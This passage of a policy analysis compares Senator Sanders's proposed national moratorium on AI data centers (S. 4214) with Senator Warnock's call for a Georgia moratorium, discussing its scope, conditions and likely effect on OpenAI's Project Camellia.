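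Congress had given the bill its final approval by 1 December, according to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026). It is unclear whether President Trump had signed it by 6 December. Its effect on Project Camellia is also uncertain, because senators may have changed the text that Harder described, and OpenAI signed its power contract before Congress acted. The original version would at least have helped the PSC with later projects by letting states treat data centers less favorably than other large customers and require them to find new power supplies or accept limits on their power use.

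### Senator Sanders's national moratorium

When Warnock called for a state moratorium, there was already a federal moratorium bill he could support. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214; U.S. Senate, 2026) on 25 March. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, planned a matching bill in the House.

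Sanders's bill is narrower than Warnock's proposal in one respect, because it covers only AI data centers. A site counts if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid-cooled hardware or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack. Project Camellia would easily qualify. Warnock's call might also cover a small building of ordinary servers, which Sanders's bill would exclude.

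In most other ways the bill goes much further. Construction could not "commence or proceed" once it became law, so builders would have to stop work already under way. Warnock did not say whether his moratorium would require that.

Unlike Sanders's plan, Warnock's would also let a developer get an exemption for one project by meeting Warnock's conditions. Sanders's halt would continue everywhere until Congress passed laws on data centers and AI and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public. Under Sanders's plan, OpenAI would have to wait for Congress even if it satisfied everyone in Effingham.

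Their demands on the data centers themselves are closer. Both senators want no increase in utility bills and no environmental harm, though Sanders's bill also covers climate change. It bars every government subsidy, so it doesn't need to define a "sweetheart" tax break. It would have the Energy Department publish quarterly reports on each site, including its noise, water use and agreements with utilities and governments, rather than ban NDAs. It would also let affected communities approve or reject a data center, which Warnock's conditions would not.

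Warnock's argument about a race to the bottom supports a national halt better than a state one. If Georgia alone stopped construction, a developer could move to Alabama or South Carolina, and Georgia would lose the tax revenue while its neighbors competed for the project. A national halt would prevent developers from moving to another state. Sanders tried to deal with foreign competition by banning exports of AI chips and other AI computing hardware to countries without similar laws. Whether that would work depends on how soon those countries could make their own hardware.

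As of 6 December 2026, Warnock does not appear to have endorsed or opposed S. 4214. Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed Sanders as the bill's only sponsor in mid-April, when it was in the Senate Commerce Committee. It is unclear whether anyone has signed on since.

Warnock had practical reasons not to back the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Noor judged it highly unlikely to pass the Senate in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, and Trump opposes a moratorium. Warnock has also said that he does not object to data centers as such, so he may not want to delay them until there is an agreement on AI and jobs. But he could have cosponsored the bill, or written a national version of his own conditions, without asking anyone in Georgia to act.
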